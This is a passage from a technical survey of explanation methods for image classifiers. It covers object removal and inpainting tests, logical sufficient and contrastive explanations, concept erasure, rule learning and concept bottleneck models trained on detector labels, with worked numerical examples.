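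A box around a person also hides much of what surrounds the racket. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) greyed out everything except one object and tested whether a network's features for it still matched other objects of the same category. Depending on the network, accuracy fell to between 28% and 67% of its original level. When a match failed, the features had typically become more like those of objects on plain backgrounds, so the grey had affected the object's features even though the object itself was unchanged. On average, the smallest third of objects kept 20% of their accuracy and the largest third kept 80%. Hiding the person next to a small racket may therefore change the prediction even if the classifier does not rely on people in particular. Other fills gave nearly the same ranking of the ten networks, which suggests that comparisons between networks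 are more reliable than any single percentage.

Inpainting leaves no box, but it can fill the gap with the wrong thing. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If someone removes the snow, the inpainting model adds more snow to match the rest of the scene. The prediction stays the same, so the snow looks irrelevant. Specifying a different background, such as grass, avoids this.

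Inpainting can also leave traces that the classifier never saw in training. The simplest check is to inpaint a patch of bare wall of the same size, which shouldn't change the prediction. Editing tools that follow written instructions need more care because, as *Seeing the Edit* (2026) points out, they regenerate the whole image. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask restores the rest of the photograph, though it may leave a visible seam.

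Cohen and colleagues reduce the problem by being stricter about which changes count. They inpaint the most important region to look like the classifier's second-ranked class, and count a success only if the prediction changes to that class. If the classifier ranks "hotel room" just below "bedroom", a change to "jigsaw puzzle" doesn't count. This filters out many meaningless changes, but it measures whether a region can be turned into something else, which isn't quite the same as whether the classifier depends on the object that was there.

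### Incomplete removal and substitutes

A mask that follows the object's exact outline leaves a hole in the same shape, and the classifier may still label a person-shaped grey patch as a person. A box hides the shape but also covers some of the surroundings. The usual compromise is to enlarge the outline mask by a few pixels. Running the test with both a tight and a larger mask shows whether the choice matters. If only the larger mask changes the prediction, the surroundings may be responsible.

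It is also unclear what belongs to an object. Removing only a bed leaves its pillows hanging in the air, but removing the pillows too makes it impossible to tell whether the bed or the pillows mattered. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats this as a question about causes. In its example, making a face older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, so the edited images should include those changes. That would suit someone studying how the classifier treats older people, but testing whether it relies on wrinkles would require leaving the hair unchanged.

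If the labeller misses one of several people, that person stays in the edited picture and the classifier can still use them. If a labeller finds each person 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will find everyone in only 51% of photographs with three people, so $R$ will come out too low. Using a lower confidence threshold and running a second labeller on the edited picture can catch many of the misses. Objects that seemed unimportant may also matter once another is gone. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed seals from drone photographs to test a seal detector, and found that removing one seal sometimes raised the detector's confidence in its neighbour.

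A low $R$ can also mean that two objects can replace each other. In the Shapley example, removing the bed lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70, and removing the pillow lowers it to 0.80. If the classifier answers "bedroom" above 0.50, neither removal changes the answer, and the test gives 0% for both. Removing both objects together lowers the score to 0.10, which does change the answer. Plumb and colleagues suggest such joint removals as future work, but they require many more tests, since 80 kinds of object form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. Shapley values already include joint removals, and sampling keeps the computation manageable for a single photograph.

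### Tests with generative editors

In the seal study, Stable Diffusion filled the gaps with ice or water, and the detector found no seals in 36 of the 44 edited photographs. The researchers also pasted the seals onto 15 new backgrounds, including offices and deserts, and the detector missed them in only 6.4% of the 660 resulting images. The two tests are good evidence that the detector relies on the seals and not on the ice. Replacing seals with boats produced a convincing boat in only 20 of the 44 attempts, and the detector still reported a seal in half of those.

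In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to vision-language models, which can state reasons for their answers. They edit whatever the model cites as a reason and ask the question again. In one case, a model identified a racket by its strings and still mentioned strings after an editor had replaced them with a solid surface.

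They let a model keep its answer after an edit, as long as it stops citing the removed object. For example, a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen may still answer "car" when the headlights are gone. By this standard, the six models responded consistently to between 44% and 60% of the edits. The figures depend somewhat on which language model does the grading. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best, changing the grader lowered the result from 61% to 53% with the same image editor.

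Ding and colleagues also check each edit automatically. An open-vocabulary detector and SAM 2 produce a mask of the target, and the edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask and less than 30% of those outside it have changed. This catches edits that failed completely, but an edit that altered a quarter of the background would still pass.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates the choice of what to edit. A language model proposes what a classifier might depend on, edits or generates images to test the idea, and revises it if the scores don't fit. The agent found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Some of the evidence comes from newly generated images with and without the suspected feature. These are weaker evidence than edits, because a generated street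 with a crosswalk probably also has more traffic lights and buildings than one without.

To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds that aren't on a beach. The agent's descriptions became more accurate as it revised them. However, all the test models use Grounding DINO to find the main object, so its false detections affect their scores, and the descriptions used as correct answers may not be completely accurate.

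*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) builds the list of concepts into the image generator. The user switches a named concept on or off, and the generator changes the relevant parts of the picture and is meant to preserve the rest. This gives more direct control than a written instruction, but only over the concepts the generator was built with. One can also erase the concept from the classifier's internal features instead of editing the picture.

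### Real photographs that contain only the suspect object

Using suitable existing photographs avoids the problems with editing. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) suspected that ImageNet classifiers recognise hummingbirds partly by bird feeders, so in *Spurious Features Everywhere* they looked for real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Several classifiers predicted "hummingbird", even for some pictures of bees on a feeder. Such photographs test whether an object alone is enough for the prediction, whereas removing the object tests whether the classifier needs it.

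Neuhaus and colleagues split each class's score into components, looked at the training images with the highest values for each, and found 322 suspicious features in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For 100 of these features, they collected 75 photographs each that showed the feature but not the class. They then measured how often a classifier gives a photograph of the class, such as a hummingbird, a higher score for that class than one of these photographs (the AUC, which is 1 if it always does and 0.5 if it guesses). The average over the 100 features was 0.80 for a ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet. A version first trained on a larger collection, which has separate classes for bird feeders and some of the other suspicious features, scored 0.91.

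The collection includes only photographs that at least two of four classifiers got wrong, so it can't show how often a typical bird feeder causes a mistake. Real photographs also bring back the problem of correlated objects. Many of the photographs found for "hummingbird" show red flowers and no feeder, and hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers. The classifiers may therefore be responding to something red and flower-like, and "bird feeder" may be the wrong name for it. Painting the feeder's flowers green and running the classifier again would help test this.

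## Explanations as logical rules over objects

In the Shapley example, removing the bed or the pillow alone left the answer "bedroom" unchanged, but removing both changed it. A logical explanation can express this because it uses sets of facts instead of single objects. An abductive explanation is a set of facts that, as long as they hold, keeps the answer the same whatever happens to the rest. A contrastive explanation is a set of facts that would change the answer if they all changed and the rest stayed the same. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them would do.

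Suppose a classifier answers "bedroom" whenever

$$3 \cdot \text{bed} + \text{lamp} - 2 \cdot \text{sink} - 1 > 0$$

where each object counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The photograph shows a bed and a lamp but no sink, so the score is 3. To test whether a set of facts is sufficient, keep those facts and give everything else the values that lower the score most:

| Facts kept | Worst case for the rest | Score | Sufficient? |
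|---|---|---|---|
| bed | no lamp, a sink | 0 | no |
| lamp, no sink | no bed | 0 | no |
| bed, lamp | a sink | 1 | yes |
| bed, no sink | no lamp | 2 | yes |

The minimal sufficient sets are {bed, lamp} and {bed, no sink}. The contrastive explanations, which are the minimal changes that change the answer, are {bed} and {lamp, no sink}. Removing the bed lowers the score to 0, which changes the answer. Removing only the lamp leaves 2 and adding only a sink leaves 1, but doing both gives 0.

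Every sufficient set shares at least one fact with every contrastive set. Otherwise, changing the facts in the contrastive set would change the answer even though the facts in the sufficient set, which guarantee that answer, stayed the same. A set that overlaps with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa. This is called the hitting-set duality, and it means that all the explanations of one kind can be derived from all those of the other.

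Suppose the detector misses the lamp. According to the labels, the score is 2, and a sink would lower it to 0. The explanation therefore wrongly includes {no sink} as a contrastive set, which means that adding a sink alone would change the answer. Because the lamp is in the room, the real score with a sink would be 1 and the answer would still be "bedroom". The explanation also loses the sufficient set {bed, lamp}. It keeps {bed, no sink}, which is still correct because it holds with or without a lamp. If the rule is right, a sufficient set needs correct labels only for the objects it names, while a contrastive set depends on all the labels.

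### Erasing concepts inside the network

Real classifiers don't come with a formula over objects, so testing a set of objects requires some way to change which ones the classifier detects. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, make this change inside the network instead of in the picture. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and the rest of the network turns the embedding into an answer. The researchers erase concepts from the embedding and check whether the answer changes. A set of concepts is sufficient if the answer stays the same when all the others are erased.

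This method gets its concepts from CLIP rather than from a detector. CLIP is a model trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, and each concept is a direction that it computes from text. For the concept "sea", Canizales and colleagues put the word into dozens of templates, such as "a photo of a …" and "a sketch of a …", and average CLIP's embeddings of the resulting captions. One linear map converts the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's space, and another converts them back. The strength of "sea" in an image is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the text direction. This similarity can be negative, and the explanations include its sign.

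They compare three ways to erase a concept. Their own, Ortho, sets the strengths of the erased concepts to zero, keeps the strengths of the others, and otherwise changes the embedding as little as possible. For an embedding $z$ and a matrix $C$ whose columns are the concept directions, the result is

$$r = z - C\,(C^\top C)^{+}\,(C^\top z - t)$$

where $t$ lists the desired strengths and $^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which works like an ordinary inverse but also exists when some directions are redundant.

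Suppose the embedding is (2, 1), the direction for "bed" is (1, 0) and the direction for "pillow" is (0.6, 0.8). Ortho measures a concept's strength as the dot product of the embedding and the concept's direction, so both concepts have a strength of 2. Simply removing the bed component leaves (0, 1), which also cuts the pillow's strength to 0.8. Ortho instead returns (0, 2.5), which reduces the bed's strength to 0 and keeps the pillow's at 2, but this requires increasing the second number from 1 to 2.5. With many overlapping concepts, the result may be unlike the embedding of any real photograph, which is similar to the problem with grey boxes.

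SPLiCE, an earlier method, rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few concept directions and leaves out the ones to be erased. The rewriting alone often changed a VGG19's predictions, so Canizales and colleagues didn't use SPLiCE for that network. LEACE, the third method, uses images labelled for the concept to find the smallest change to the embedding that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. It is slow because it needs a new calculation for each set of concepts.

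To check whether an erased concept is gone, the researchers trained separate concept activation vectors on labelled images. In a ResNet18, the measured strength of "horns" was 0.77. Mapping the embedding to CLIP's space and back lowered it to 0.65, and also erasing "horns" while in CLIP's space lowered it to 0.42. For the VGG19, the mapping alone lowered it from 0.99 to 0.44. By this measure, the erasure is incomplete, and much of the change in the VGG19 comes from the mapping.

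### One test instead of astronomically many

A sufficient set must preserve the classifier's answer whichever of the other concepts are erased. If ten of 300 concepts are kept, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the others to check. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the original answer to a different one. Under this assumption, if the answer stays the same when all the other concepts are erased, it stays the same for every other combination too, so a single run of the network's last part is enough.

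The bedroom rule shows how this can fail. Suppose the photograph contains a bed, a lamp and a sink, which gives a score of 1. Erasing the lamp and the sink leaves 3 − 1 = 2, so {bed} passes the test. But restoring only the sink lowers the score to 0, and the answer changes. {bed} is therefore not sufficient. It passed only because the test erased the sink, which is evidence against "bedroom".

To test the assumption, Canizales and colleagues took the most common sufficient sets and restored ten random concepts one at a time. The answer stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the classifier and the kind of image. The assumption is a reasonable approximation at 99%, but at 53% many of the sets are not sufficient by the definition, because restoring just a few concepts often changes the answer. They expect the original answer to return once about half of the concepts are restored,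 because the embedding is then close to the unedited one.

Canizales and colleagues also prove that minimal contrastive sets don't need the assumption. That holds if all smaller sets have been ruled out, but two of their three algorithms shrink a set by trying to drop one concept at a time. Suppose that erasing a bed, a lamp and a rug together changes the classifier's answer, and so does erasing the bed alone, but erasing any two of them doesn't. These algorithms would then report all three objects and miss the smaller explanation, the bed.

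The simplest algorithm, NaiveEnum, tries every set of one or two concepts. XpEnum uses the duality: it proposes a hitting set of the contrastive sets found so far and tests whether it is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm shrinks it to a minimal sufficient set. If not, changing everything outside it must have changed the answer, so the algorithm shrinks that outside part to a minimal contrastive set. On the original bedroom photograph, it needs four proposals (here, "changing" a fact means reversing it):

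| Facts kept | Score with everything else changed | Explanation found |
|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | contrastive: {lamp, no sink} |
| lamp | −2 | contrastive: {bed} |
| bed, lamp | 1 | sufficient: {bed, lamp} |
| bed, no sink | 2 | sufficient: {bed, no sink} |

After that, every hitting set contains a sufficient set that the algorithm has already found, so it stops. With hundreds of concepts, it can't finish, so Canizales and colleagues stop it after 250 rounds. The algorithm took five to ten minutes for 700 images with Ortho or SPLiCE but often exceeded ten hours with LEACE. The third algorithm, XpSatEnum, tests the explanations found for each image on all the other images of the same kind and favours explanations that apply widely.

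### Results on RIVAL-10 and EuroSAT

Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP itself, ResNet18s and VGG19s. The images came from RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land. They explained groups of images with the same outcome, such as all the deer that a classifier recognised or all the trucks that it misclassified. The lists had 150 to 300 concepts, chosen from words that are common in COCO's captions. With Ortho, these were among the most common sufficient sets for correctly classified images:

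| Classifier | Class | Sufficient on its own | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | frog | reptile | 94% |
| CLIP | deer | hunting | 74% |
| ResNet18 | car | taxi | 86% |
| VGG19 | cat | milk | 57% |
| ResNet18 | annual crop | plate | 99% |
| VGG19 | annual crop | modest | 96% |

Few of the cars are likely to be taxis. The researchers had removed words too similar to the class names, so "taxi" is probably the nearest remaining word to "car". "Plate" and "modest" are harder to justify as reasons for recognising a field from above. Canizales and colleagues suggest that explanations with irrelevant concepts can reveal spurious reasoning in a classifier. But the directions may just have the wrong names, as with the 2018 decomposition method. A poor map between the two embedding spaces could also produce irrelevant concepts. The researchers acknowledge this for the VGG19s, which had the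 worst maps and the fewest plausible explanations.

In most groups, a set of ten or fewer explanations included at least one that applied to each image. This was easier to achieve because each image has so many explanations. For the cars, XpSatEnum with Ortho found an average of 548 sufficient sets and 1,602 contrastive ones per image. The most common explanations were often the same in two separate halves of a group, which is better evidence that they hold across the group.

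The explanations depend heavily on the erasure method. For the same cars and the same ResNet18, erasing "civic" (presumably the Honda) was a contrastive explanation for 88% of the images with LEACE and 47% with SPLiCE. With Ortho, the most common contrastive set contained six concepts and applied to 19% of the images. All three methods are meant to explain the same thing about the same network, so at least two of these results must be misleading.

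### Text directions and detections

Canizales and colleagues also used an image editor to remove concepts from the pictures. For example, they removed the sea and the freight from photographs of ships, because erasing both concepts inside the network had changed the answer. In 96% of the edited images, the classifier still gave the original answer, and the removed concepts still had positive strengths in the embedding. The researchers suggest that encoders infer a concept from its context. The direction for "sea" may also partly represent ships, since captions often mention the two together, in which case erasing it would remove part of the network's representation of the ship. Under either explanation, a changed answer after erasing the "sea" direction doesn't show that the classifier needs to see water.

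When a detector labels a box "sea", a person can look at the box to check whether it contains any sea. A text direction for "sea" has no box to check, and its strength can be high either because the image shows the sea or because it shows something that people associate with the sea. Text directions also can't count or locate objects. However, they need no labelled images and cover words such as "hunting", which no detector can draw a box around. Most importantly, researchers can erase text directions inside the network, whereas a detector only outputs a list.

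A detector could label whether each of a few thousand images contains a bed, and these labels could be used to learn a direction for "bed", as in TCAV, or to run LEACE. The direction would also pick up the bed's usual surroundings, as other concept activation vectors do, and any systematic mistakes by the detector.

### Prime implicants over concept scores

The test for sufficiency becomes exact if the classifier is simple enough. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) presents such a classifier, a concept bottleneck model. The model scores each concept by the similarity CLIP computes between the image and a phrase, then rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. For each class, it puts each concept's score through a learned curve and adds the resulting values to get the class's total. The curves come from an ensemble of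 decision trees, which the method splits into a separate part for each concept.

Logicians call a minimal sufficient set a prime implicant. For a sum of separate curves, the worst case is easy to find, because each concept has its own worst value. Let $\delta_j(z)$ be how much concept $j$, with score $z$, favours the predicted class over a rival, and let $\delta_0$ be the constant part. A set $S$ is sufficient if, for every rival,

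$$\delta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \delta_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \min_{z} \delta_j(z) > 0$$

where $x_j$ is the concept's actual score in the image. This is the same calculation as in the bedroom table, and it requires neither erasure nor the monotonicity assumption.

For one EuroSAT image of a highway, the prime implicant has four concepts: high scores for "on-ramps and off-ramps", "bridges, overpasses, and intersections" and "markings and lanes for traffic", and the image's score for "docks, piers, and marinas", which counts against "highway". Three other concepts affect the highway score, but even their worst values wouldn't change the answer. On EuroSAT, with ten concepts per class, the prime implicant includes an average of 4.7 of each class's concepts. The full explanation can be longer, since it has to rule out all nine other classes. Linear bottleneck models average 4.8, so the curves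 don't make the explanations much shorter.

The curves do improve the choice of concepts. A CLIP score often has little effect until it passes some level. Bénard and colleagues give an example in which the class score is 0 while concept $a$ is below 0.5 and $10(a - 0.5)$ above it. An irrelevant concept $b$ equals $1 - 2a$ when $a$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A linear model can't bend at 0.5 using $a$ alone, but $10a + 5b - 5$ fits perfectly, so it gives $b$ a large weight. The curves can bend at 0.5 without $b$, so the new model can leave it out. When the researchers added a noisy, clipped copy of every concept to the list for EuroSAT and used five concepts per class, half of the concepts chosen by the linear model were copies, compared with none for the new model.

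This doesn't ensure that the names are right. Even the new model treats "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" as evidence for "forest". Bénard and colleagues attribute such errors to the blue-green colour of forests in satellite images, which CLIP may associate with water. A prime implicant containing that phrase would correctly describe the model's arithmetic but mislead readers about what the picture shows.

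In a study of xView, a collection of overhead images in which some cars are only a few pixels wide, the detector is the model being explained, not the source of the concepts. Bénard and colleagues trained a detector called RTMDet to find vehicles, aircraft and boats, then fitted their model as a surrogate for the detector's class scores. CLIP scored two crops of each detected object against 73 concepts. One crop showed just the object, and the other was ten times as wide and high. The concepts described either shapes, such as "cross-shaped object", or surroundings, such as "a satellite image of a harbor". The table shows how often the surrogate reproduced the detector's class, with equal weight for each class.

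| Concepts per class | Linear surrogate | With curves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 93% |

The curves clearly help, especially with few concepts. But boats are on water and cars are on roads, so a surrogate could use the surroundings to match the detector's output closely even if the detector relied only on shapes. For one car, the two positive concepts were the road and a "white blurry shape on darker background". Testing whether the detector needs the road would require pasting the car onto a different background. The surrogate also explains only how the detector classifies an object, not how it finds one.

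### Rules about how parts are arranged

An explanation that lists only which objects are present can't describe how they are arranged. In the Picasso dataset, each face has its eyes, nose and mouth either in their normal places or mixed up. Both classes contain the same parts, so listing the parts doesn't distinguish them. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, use rules that include the parts' positions to explain classifiers trained on these faces.

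They first train a small model on the classifier's internal activations to mark where each part is. For each part, they keep the largest marked area and take its centre. They then compute the relations from these centres. Part A is "top of" part B if it is higher and its horizontal distance from B is at most twice the vertical distance. If the nose is 40 pixels above the mouth and 3 to the left, it is "top of" the mouth. If it is 30 to the left instead, it is both "top of" and "left of" the mouth.

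These facts go into Aleph, an inductive logic programming (ILP) program that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. Aleph picks a face that the classifier accepted and writes down the most specific rule that fits it. It then looks for a shorter rule, using only some of those conditions, that covers many accepted faces and few rejected ones. It removes the faces that this rule covers and repeats the process with the rest. A resulting rule might be "the image is a face if it contains a nose and a mouth, and the nose is top of the mouth". Boxes from an object detector could supply the same kinds of facts, but marking the parts from the classifier's own activations also shows that the network has information about where they are.

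*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) describes CoReX, which treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as a possible concept, so it doesn't need a list of parts. CoReX traces which pixels contributed to the answer through each filter, and a person can name the filter by looking at the images in which it mattered most. Aleph then learns rules from the located concepts, such as "it is a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle".

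Finzel and colleagues measured how often the rules agreed with the network. They also measured the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, after silencing some of its filters. In one condition, they silenced only the filters with low relevance. In the other, they also silenced the filters that appeared in the rules.

| Images | Rules agree with network | F1, low-relevance filters silenced | F1, rule filters silenced too |
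|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso faces (training) | 98.6% | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Picasso faces (test) | 99.8% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Women or men (test) | 99.8% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue (test) | 99.8% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Teapots or vases (training) | 99.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agreement is close to perfect in every row, but it is weak evidence. The rules seem to have been learned from the same images on which they were tested, and Aleph memorises any example that no rule covers. The silencing test is more informative. For the Picasso faces, it shows that the network depends on the filters in the rules, although silencing an equal number of other relevant filters for comparison would have made the test stronger. For the teapots, the rules match the network's output 99.7% of the time, yet silencing their filters changes nothing. Other filters may also respond to spouts and handles, or the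 network may recognise teapots in some other way.

Silencing a filter tests whether the network depends on a concept, but not whether it depends on the relation between concepts. Mirroring the photograph would test the relation in the teapot rule. The spout would move to the left of the handle, so the rule would no longer apply, but the network would probably still classify the image as a teapot. Finzel and colleagues note that the rule holds only for teapots facing one way. It may describe how people usually photograph teapots more than how the network recognises them.

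A missing concept can make a rule fail, as the missing lamp did earlier. The rules rejected one teapot that the network recognised correctly, because the spout was not among the most relevant concepts extracted for that photograph. This omission may be informative, since the network might have relied less on the spout there. If a detector had missed the spout, the same failure would give no information about the network.

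In a small study, four bird experts ranked explanations of a classifier for sparrows and blackbirds. They preferred heatmaps combined with verbal rules to either alone. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds, so the result is much less reliable for blackbirds.

### Adding background knowledge

The rules described so far can use only the names that the labeller supplies. Concept induction adds a hierarchy of categories. If the photographs that strongly activate a neuron each contain a sofa, a stool or an armchair, and the photographs that don't activate it contain none, concept induction can propose "seat", even if no photograph has that label. Dalal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, apply this to ADE20K's object lists,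 with a hierarchy built from Wikipedia's categories. The method needs only a list of what is in each photograph, which any object detector can provide, whereas naming neurons by overlap requires masks.

Dalal and colleagues then treat the proposed name as a hypothesis. They search the web for the name to collect new images, and compare the neuron's activations on these with those on images of other things. They use the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether images from one group tend to rank higher than images from the other. Testing on new images is better than simply accepting the best-scoring name. However, a significant result shows only that the neuron responds more to seats than to the comparison images. It might respond even more to something that wasn't tested. Also, if 100 useless names were tested at the 5% level, about five would pass by chance.

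Background knowledge can also help find contrastive explanations. A scene graph represents a photograph as a network of objects and relations, such as "pillow on bed" and "lamp next to bed". Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Choose Your Data Wisely*, look for the photograph that the classifier labels differently and that takes the fewest or smallest changes to reach. The hierarchy determines the size of each change, so replacing a bed with a sofa is a smaller change than replacing it with a sink. The explanation is the list of changes. If the nearest such photograph to the bedroom is a living room, the explanation might be "replace the bed with a sofa". Dimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Your Data*, compare whole graphs, including how the objects are connected. Calculating the smallest set of changes between two graphs exactly is very slow, so they train a neural network to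 estimate which graphs are close.

Comparing two real photographs avoids the artefacts of editing, but the photographs may differ in ways that the graphs don't include. If the living room is also brighter, the light may have changed the classifier's answer. Making the proposed change in the original photograph and running the classifier again would test this.

These explanations also depend on the labels of two photographs instead of one. If a model generates the graphs and misses the lamp in the bedroom but finds the one in the living room, "add a lamp" will appear on the list of changes although both rooms have one. The extra change also makes the two photographs seem less similar, so the method may choose a different photograph and give a different explanation.

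## Training a classifier on concept labels written by an object detector

Most of the methods described so far explain a classifier that someone has already trained. Concept bottleneck models instead use concept labels during training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave them their name and divided them into a concept layer $g$, which turns the image $x$ into one score per concept, and an answer layer $f$, which computes the answer from those scores:

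$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

If the answer layer is linear, each concept contributes its score times its weight, and the classifier's score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. A user can also correct a concept's score. For example, a radiologist who sees that a "bone spur" is only a flaw in the x-ray can change its score and check whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

Koh and colleagues trained such models to grade knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts and to identify the bird species in CUB using 112 attributes. The answer layer can be trained on the true concept labels, on the concept layer's scores, or jointly with the concept layer. These three versions misidentified the species in 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% of the bird images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training probably did best of the three because the concept scores can shift to help predict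 the species, but this also makes their meaning less certain.

### Labels from people and from CLIP

Training a concept layer requires a label for every concept in every photograph. For CUB's 312 original attributes, that is 3.7 million labels. The people who supplied them were not bird experts, and only one person judged each attribute in each photograph, so the labels contain many mistakes. Koh and colleagues corrected for this by majority vote, so if more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. A list of 2,202 concepts for Places365's training photographs would require about four billion labels, which would take one person about 125 years at one label per second without a break.

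*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced LF-CBM, a method that needs no human concept labels. It prompts the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. CLIP then computes how similar each phrase is to each training photograph, and the concept layer learns to give high scores to the same photographs as CLIP. With 25 to 35 concepts per scene, the classifier reached 43.7% accuracy on Places365, compared with 48.6% for an unrestricted network.

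However, a high CLIP similarity between an image and a concept doesn't mean that the concept is in the image. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, point out that LF-CBM's concepts included "loud music", which can't be seen. Their method replaces CLIP similarities with detections from Grounding DINO.

### From a list of phrases to a classifier

VLG-CBM (the letters stand for "vision-language-guided") starts from an existing network, whose features it leaves unchanged, and adds the two layers:

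1. A language model lists visual features for each class. For "bedroom", these might be "bed", "pillow" and "lamp".
2. Grounding DINO searches each training photograph for the features listed for that photograph's true class.
3. The method drops every box with a confidence below 0.15.
4. It deletes any concept that has no box left in the whole training set. This is meant to remove concepts like "loud music".
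5. Each photograph gets a 1 for every concept with a box and a 0 for all the others, including those the detector never looked for.
6. The concept layer learns to predict these labels from the network's features. Some of the training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept.
7. A linear answer layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores. As in ELUDE, a penalty sets most of its weights to zero.

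The detector labels only the training data. A new photograph passes through only the network and the two layers, whereas some classifiers run a detector on every image. For one photograph of a bobolink, a black and white songbird, the largest contributions came from "black v on the back" (4.30) and "black and white striped head" (1.94).

The positions of the boxes are used only to crop images, and cropping barely improves accuracy, so a labeller that only marked whether each concept was present would have worked almost as well. On CUB, accuracy was 75.73% without crops, 75.83% when crops replaced a fifth of the images, and 72.29% when they replaced all of them.

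Srivastava and colleagues also compared Grounding DINO's labels with CUB's human ones:

| Confidence threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.15 | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| 0.20 | 71.2% | 87.1% |

Raising the threshold removed true and false reports in about the same proportion, so within this range the detector's confidence is a poor guide to whether a bird has the attribute. The threshold also hardly affected the classifier's accuracy, which, with about five concepts per class, stayed between 75.7% and 75.8% on CUB and between 41.2% and 41.9% on Places365. Training may be robust to labelling errors, or the classifier may not need correct labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that on other datasets the concept scores were up to about 37 points worse than those of a model trained with some human labels.

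### Searching only for the true class's concepts

Step 2 saves a lot of computation, but it also changes what the labels mean. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) estimates that searching all of ImageNet's photographs for every concept would take about 300 days on one GPU.

Suppose there are 100 photographs of bedrooms and 900 of other scenes, and the language model lists "lamp" only for bedrooms. Lamps appear in 60 of the bedrooms and 200 of the other scenes. The detector finds 95% of them and wrongly reports a lamp in 30% of the photographs without one. (These numbers are invented.)

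| | Detector searches every photograph | Detector searches only bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs labelled "lamp" | 469 | 69 |
| Share of these labels that are correct | 53% | 83% |
| Share of real lamps with a label | 95% | 22% |
| Share of "lamp" labels on bedrooms | 15% | 100% |

Searching only the bedrooms reduces the false positives from 222 to 12, so the labels look more precise. But it also labels all 200 lamps in other scenes "absent".

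The concept layer learns the probability that a photograph has the label "lamp". That probability is 95% for a bedroom with a lamp, 30% for a bedroom without one, and zero for every other scene. If the layer learns this perfectly, its "lamp" score will mostly measure whether the photograph shows a bedroom, and a bedroom without a lamp will score higher than a living room with three lamps.

The 12 remaining false positives are all on bedrooms, which is why the layer gives bedrooms without lamps a score of 30% instead of zero. If the detector reported a lamp in every bedroom, the "lamp" label would just duplicate the class label. Grounding DINO can come close to this because it tends to report any object mentioned in the prompt and the threshold of 0.15 is low.

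The problem is smaller for concepts that several classes share. If "lamp" is on the lists for bedrooms and living rooms, its score can't separate the two as easily, though it will still be near zero for an office with a desk lamp. Every class would have to list "lamp" for its labels to depend only on what the detector finds. The class also affects the labels if the language model writes "bedside lamp" for bedrooms and "table lamp" for living rooms, because identical lamps will then train different concepts depending on the class.

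The majority vote on CUB has a similar effect, because the concept layer can learn the labels by recognising the species. But many species share a CUB concept such as black wings, whereas a phrase from the language model may belong to only one species.

The classifier's accuracy is still valid, because it isn't given the class of a test photograph. But when a lamp is given as the reason for classifying a photograph as a bedroom, that explanation may mean only that the photograph looks like a bedroom.

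### Information leakage and random concepts

This is a case of information leakage, which Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected in a bottleneck model for birds. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

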